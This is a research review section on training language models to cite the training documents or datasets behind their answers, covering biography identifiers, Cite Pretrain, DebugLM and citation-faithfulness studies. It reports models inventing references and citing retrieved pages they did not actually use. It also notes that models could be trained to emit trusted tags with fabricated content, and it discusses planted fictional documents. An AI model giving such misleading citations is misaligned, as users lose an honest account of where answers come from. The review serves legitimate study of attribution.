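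Researchers could run the test by Ashkinaze and colleagues, which attributes right and wrong figures to real news sites, on MeCo's existing models and the ordinary models trained for comparison, to check whether labelled pretraining strengthens the very weak link between a site's reliability and its influence. A single rating per site would still be a crude standard. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) points out that a source's credibility can depend on the claim, so a site that reports football scores accurately may be wrong about migraines.

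## Training models to name the documents they learned from

A model pretrained with web addresses may get better at telling sources apart, but it does not learn to add an address to its answers. Several research groups have trained models to do something similar. If asked when the Halden footbridge opened, such a model would answer "1931" and then give the identifier of a training document that supports this date. It has no search tool and no access to the corpus, so it must recall both from its weights. Influence and retrieval methods, by contrast, search the corpus after the model has answered.

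### Identifiers for invented biographies

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on 100,000 short documents about invented people. Each document combines facts about two to four people, such as one person's birth date and another's employer, and no fact appears in more than one document. Each document's identifier joins the first three letters of those people's surnames, for example "bro-goo-aus-joh".

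The researchers continued the pretraining of a 1.1-billion-parameter model on all the documents, with the identifiers included in the text. Then they finetuned it on questions about half of the documents. Each example had a question q, an answer r and the identifier c of the document with the answer, and training minimised

L = −log p(r | q) − log p(c | q, r).

The test questions covered the other half of the documents, which the model had trained on along with their identifiers but had never practised citing. A developer training on a web corpus would face the same situation, because nobody could write practice questions for every page.

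The model did poorly on the untaught half when the identifier appeared only once, at the start or end of a document. With the identifier at the end, the model learns to predict it from the whole document, but a user's question supplies only one fact. Repeating the identifier after every sentence worked much better. The model then answered 88.8% of the questions correctly and ranked the right document first for 47.3% of those, so it got both parts right for about 42% of all questions. It could hardly have done this from surnames alone, since a typical surname occurs in about 540 documents. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers, the 47.3% fell to 39.8%.

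Placing the identifier once, at the end, also worked reasonably well if the model learned to write out the rest of the document before naming it, but this makes every answer longer.

Varying the text by shuffling the sentences within each document, while keeping its identifier, also improved citations. Copying a fact into other documents, each with its own identifier, improved the answers but not the citations. Popular claims on the web usually get their variety in this second way, by appearing on many different pages.

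Khalifa and colleagues also had to change the usual way of packing several documents into one training sequence, because in early experiments the model linked identifiers to facts from neighbouring documents. They solved this by preventing the model from drawing on one document while predicting the text of another.

Repeating identifiers increased the number of training tokens by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary Wikipedia text than a model trained on the same biographies without identifiers. The biographies are much simpler than web pages. They average 57 tokens, every fact follows a fixed template, and each question has exactly one right document. Even in this simple setting, documents with more facts were harder to cite.

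### Titles for real pages

In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) moved to real text. Their corpus of about 392 million tokens draws on Wikipedia, Common Crawl, scientific papers from arXiv, and RepliQA, a collection of fictional documents that could not have been in the models' original pretraining data.

Each document's identifier is its title. In a preliminary test, a small model given the full text of a paper picked the right title 53.3% of the time. When the identifiers were numbers that grouped similar papers together, it picked the right number 2.0% of the time. Many web pages have no usable title, so a language model wrote titles for them, renamed documents that shared a title, and merged near-duplicates.

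The simplest training method, passive indexing, adds the title at the end of each stretch of text. The researchers' own method, active indexing, also trains the model on machine-written exercises in two directions. For the footbridge, they might look like this:

- **Source to fact.** The question names a document, such as "A History of Halden's Bridges", and asks what it contains about the footbridge. The answer gives the details.
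- **Fact to source.** The question asks how the flood changed the town's river crossings. The answer combines facts from two to four documents and gives a title after each claim.

These exercises totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the size of the corpus. The table shows citation precision for Qwen2.5 models. For the Wikipedia and Common Crawl questions, precision is the share of citations that support the claim. For the other two sets of questions, it is the share that match the one expected document.

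| Source of the questions | 7B, no indexing | 7B, passive | 3B, active | 7B, active | 14B, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 20.0% | 24.1% | 23.9% | 30.9% | 40.9% |
| Common Crawl | 5.9% | 8.9% | 19.7% | 29.3% | 33.2% |
| Scientific papers | 0.6% | 2.4% | 20.0% | 32.6% | 34.8% |
| Fictional documents | 0.9% | 2.4% | 10.5% | 24.4% | 30.8% |

Passive indexing barely helped. Repeating the title after each fact did little better, although it had worked for the biographies. Active indexing helped a lot, and larger models gained more from it, but most citations were still wrong, even from the 14-billion-parameter model.

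General ability does not make up for a lack of citation training. GPT-4.1, a much stronger model, answered far more questions correctly, but its citation precision was 23.0% on Wikipedia and zero on Common Crawl and the scientific papers. The comparison is a little unfair to GPT-4.1, because the researchers could restrict only their own models to titles that exist in the corpus.

In a separate experiment on the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues varied the amount of extra text. Citations kept improving as the exercises grew to 16 times the size of the original documents, while going over the original documents more often did not help. The repetition did improve memorisation, raising the share of full documents whose titles the model could name from 27.0% to 74.6%. But when the model had only a question and its own answer, the figure fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. Active indexing reached 95.2%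 and 54.2% on the same two tests. A model can evidently learn which title follows a text without learning which document a fact came from.

A model might also guess a title that sounds like the question. To check this, the researchers sorted questions by how closely the right title resembled the question and answer, compared with all the other titles. Precision was 55.9% when the right title was among the closest, and still 40.0% in the hardest group, where about 760 other titles were closer on average. The model therefore used clues in the titles but had also learned links between facts and documents.

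Most of the loss in general language ability came from the narrow corpus. After the models were trained on the fictional documents alone, their perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of next-token prediction error, rose from 6.7 to 32.2 without titles, 54.3 with passive indexing and 26.5 with active indexing. The varied exercises in active indexing seem to have offset some of the damage.

### Naming a dataset instead of a page

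A developer who wants to fix a fault in a model may only need to know which dataset caused it. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore gave each dataset its own tag in *DEBUGLM*. They trained two 8-billion-parameter models on five datasets, four through supervised finetuning and one through reinforcement learning. The datasets covered invented authors, medical conversations, common misconceptions, harmful requests and hazardous science. Each example appeared once unchanged and once with a debugging token before the prompt and the dataset's tag after the answer. The trained models name a dataset only when the debugging token is present.

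The researchers compared this with methods that take an answer from an untagged model and work out which dataset it resembles.

| Method | Right dataset, Llama-3-8B | Right dataset, Qwen-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 58.0% | 57.2% |
| Embeddings | 90.9% | 91.7% |
| Longest shared word sequence | 94.4% | 94.2% |
| Separate classifier with 1 billion parameters | 98.0% | 98.6% |
| DebugLM | 95.9% | 95.7% |

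The classifier's score weakens the case for DebugLM. The classifier was given only the answer, so these datasets must be easy to tell apart by subject and style. DebugLM could score well by recognising a medical answer as medical, without retaining where it learned the medicine. Mo and colleagues respond with a test in which the answers are single letters. DebugLM still usually named the right dataset, while the comparison methods nearly always failed on one of the two datasets tested. However, DebugLM was given the question as well as the letter, and the other methods were given only the letter.

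DebugLM also outperformed the comparison methods in a version with 199 tags, one for each invented author. This result is better evidence because the datasets no longer differ in style.

Scores on the MMLU exam fell from 58.6% to 52.1% for Llama and from 70.1% to 68.7% for Qwen. The higher scores come from the models before any of this training, so the drops may be due to the five datasets rather than the tags. Pretraining data is also much harder to handle than five tidy collections, and the researchers do not know whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources.

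### Wrong titles, copied claims and crowded corpora

Chatbots that cite from memory often invent references. Huang and colleagues mention studies from 2023 and 2024 that found hallucination rates of 86% and up to 91.4%. Their system and the one for biographies prevent this by allowing only identifiers that exist in the corpus, so the model has to choose a real document even if it has not memorized a source. Huang and colleagues' model once gave a good explanation of why online communities decline as they grow, but cited an article about the far right in Canada three times as support. Such errors are harder to catch than invented titles, because the reader has to read the document instead of just searching for its title.

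Copied claims create a different problem. If a thousand pages repeat that barley tea shortens migraines, naming any of them is technically correct, and nothing in the training teaches the model which page came first. The model would probably choose using clues in the titles, and a copy called "Cold barley tea for migraines" is closer to most users' questions than a trial report called "Chilled barley infusion in episodic headache". The biographies avoided this problem because each fact appeared in only one document.

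Scale may be the hardest obstacle. OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents, and singling out one of them takes about 32 bits. Storing one arbitrary link per document would take about 100 billion bits. At the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured under good conditions, those links would use all the capacity of a model with 50 billion parameters. Titles that can be predicted from a document's content need fewer bits, but most pages contain many facts to link. Active indexing would also take much more compute. At the same ratio of exercises to text, it would add about 106 trillion tokens to FineWeb's 15 trillion.

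Khalifa and colleagues suggest giving identifiers only to sources known to be reliable, such as Wikipedia. This would be less expensive, but it could make the citations more misleading. A model that learned the barley tea claim from a remedy blog could cite only a Wikipedia article, which would make the claim look better sourced than it is.

### Whether the named document caused the answer

A correct identifier shows that the model can connect an answer to a document that supports it, but the answer may still have come from somewhere else. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026), which studies models for tabular data, points out that knowing a dataset's origin does not show how a model would behave if an example had been left out of its training data.

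A model can often name the right Wikipedia article without knowing the answer to the question. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model achieved 20.0% precision on Wikipedia before it had trained on the titled corpus, because Wikipedia titles are usually the names of the things people ask about. In another of Huang and colleagues' tests, a small Llama model named the right article for 59.6% of trivia questions but answered only 34.7% correctly.

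These systems also produce the answer before the citation, so the citation could be a plausible match found afterwards. None of the three citation studies retrained a model without the named source to see whether its answer changed.

### Citing pages found by live search

Most chatbots that cite sources find them through live search. Readers can open the retrieved pages, which can be newer than the model. A title the model recalls from memory refers to the version in its training corpus. For example, a model trained on an early copy of the bixonimania preprint could keep citing the trial long after the preprint was withdrawn.

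Search also tends to give better answers than memory when it works well. On the fictional documents, Huang and colleagues' actively indexed 7-billion-parameter model answered 31.9% of questions correctly from memory. A system that used search scored 62.2% with a good search method and 19.8% when most results came from a weaker one. The best combinations of memory and search scored 62.5% and 36.1% in those two cases.

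But a citation to a retrieved page can also misrepresent where an answer came from. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) call a citation correct if the page supports the claim, and faithful if the page also influenced it. They gave six models questions and retrieved passages. When an answer contained a date from the passages, they changed that date throughout the passages and asked again. A model that still gave the original date must have relied on memory.

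This happened in 1.2% to 15.7% of classifiable cases, and more often in larger models of the same family. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these answers still included a citation, although every passage now gave a different date. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying them.

The rates depend on how much the researchers changed the dates. Qwen2.5-14B gave 8.5% of its answers from memory after changes of 2 to 5 years and 17.6% after changes of more than a century. Relying on memory is also sensible when a page has the wrong date. The problem is that the model then cites a page it did not use.

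### Naming a source and judging it

Suppose a corpus includes a page called "Twelve Kitchen Cures Your Doctor Forgot", which claims that cold barley tea shortens a migraine. When a user asks about the tea, the model answers that it works and names the page. The citation could be perfect, since the page is in the corpus, supports the answer, and may even be where the model learned the claim. If the user asks whether the page is trustworthy, the model may well answer that it isn't. But if the next user asks for a plan to manage migraines and doesn't request sources, the model could still recommend barley tea.

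The loss used for the biographies explains why this can happen. Its terms, −log p(r | q) and −log p(c | q, r), reward the model for giving the answer in the training example and naming the matching document. If the example pairs a false claim with the page that contains it, the model lowers the loss by learning both. Training would take reliability into account only if someone chose the examples with it in mind.

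In *Cite Pretrain*, a citation can be accurate even when the claim is made up, because fictional documents written for the dataset count as correct sources. One question asks when Copenhagen's 2023 basketball season ended. The expected answer is 19 May, a made-up date from the fictional document "Intramural Sports: A Growing Trend in Copenhagen". The model gave that date but cited Wikipedia's article on Copenhagen, which counted as an error. It would have earned full marks if it had cited the fictional document.

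Models can also reject a claim without naming its source. In *Epistemic Goggles*, Penman (2026) found that after finetuning on documents with clear warnings, Qwen3-8B identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Penman then trained small networks, called Goggles, that alter the gradients during finetuning. They are trained to make the finetuned model answer as the original model would if told in its prompt that the documents are fictional. With Goggles and no warnings in the documents, the rate rose to about 91%.

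One version taught the model that the AI safety organisation Redwood Research had planted the documents as a test. After training on the claim that Ed Sheeran won an Olympic sprint, this model rejected the claim in 99% of its answers but mentioned the supposed source in only 10% of those rejections. When the claims were about an invented dentist, it rejected them 90% of the time and named the source in 79% of the rejections. Much of the difference is probably because all the questions about the dentist invoked the planted claims, while only some of those about Sheeran did.

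Penman's method requires someone to decide in advance which documents to treat as fictional, so it does not teach a model to work out which sources deserve trust. DebugLM does not teach this either. In a further experiment, Mo and colleagues trained it to refuse questions related to a dataset when the developer puts that dataset's tag in the prompt. It refused nearly all of those questions and kept answering questions related to other datasets, but the developer chose which dataset to block. The researchers also warn that someone could train a model to output a trusted tag with fabricated information.

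Users may expect a model that gives its sources to also give more weight to reliable ones. Ashkinaze and colleagues surveyed 299 language model users in the United States, and most agreed that a model should change its answer more for a reliable source than for an unreliable one, but the models in their experiments hardly did so.

A developer could try to close this gap outside the model by looking up each named source in a list of reliability ratings, then adding a warning or withholding the answer if the rating is low. The list would have to cover obscure sites and give separate ratings for different subjects, and the model would have to name the right documents. The best precision in the Qwen results was 40.9%, so most lookups would be for a document that does not support the answer.
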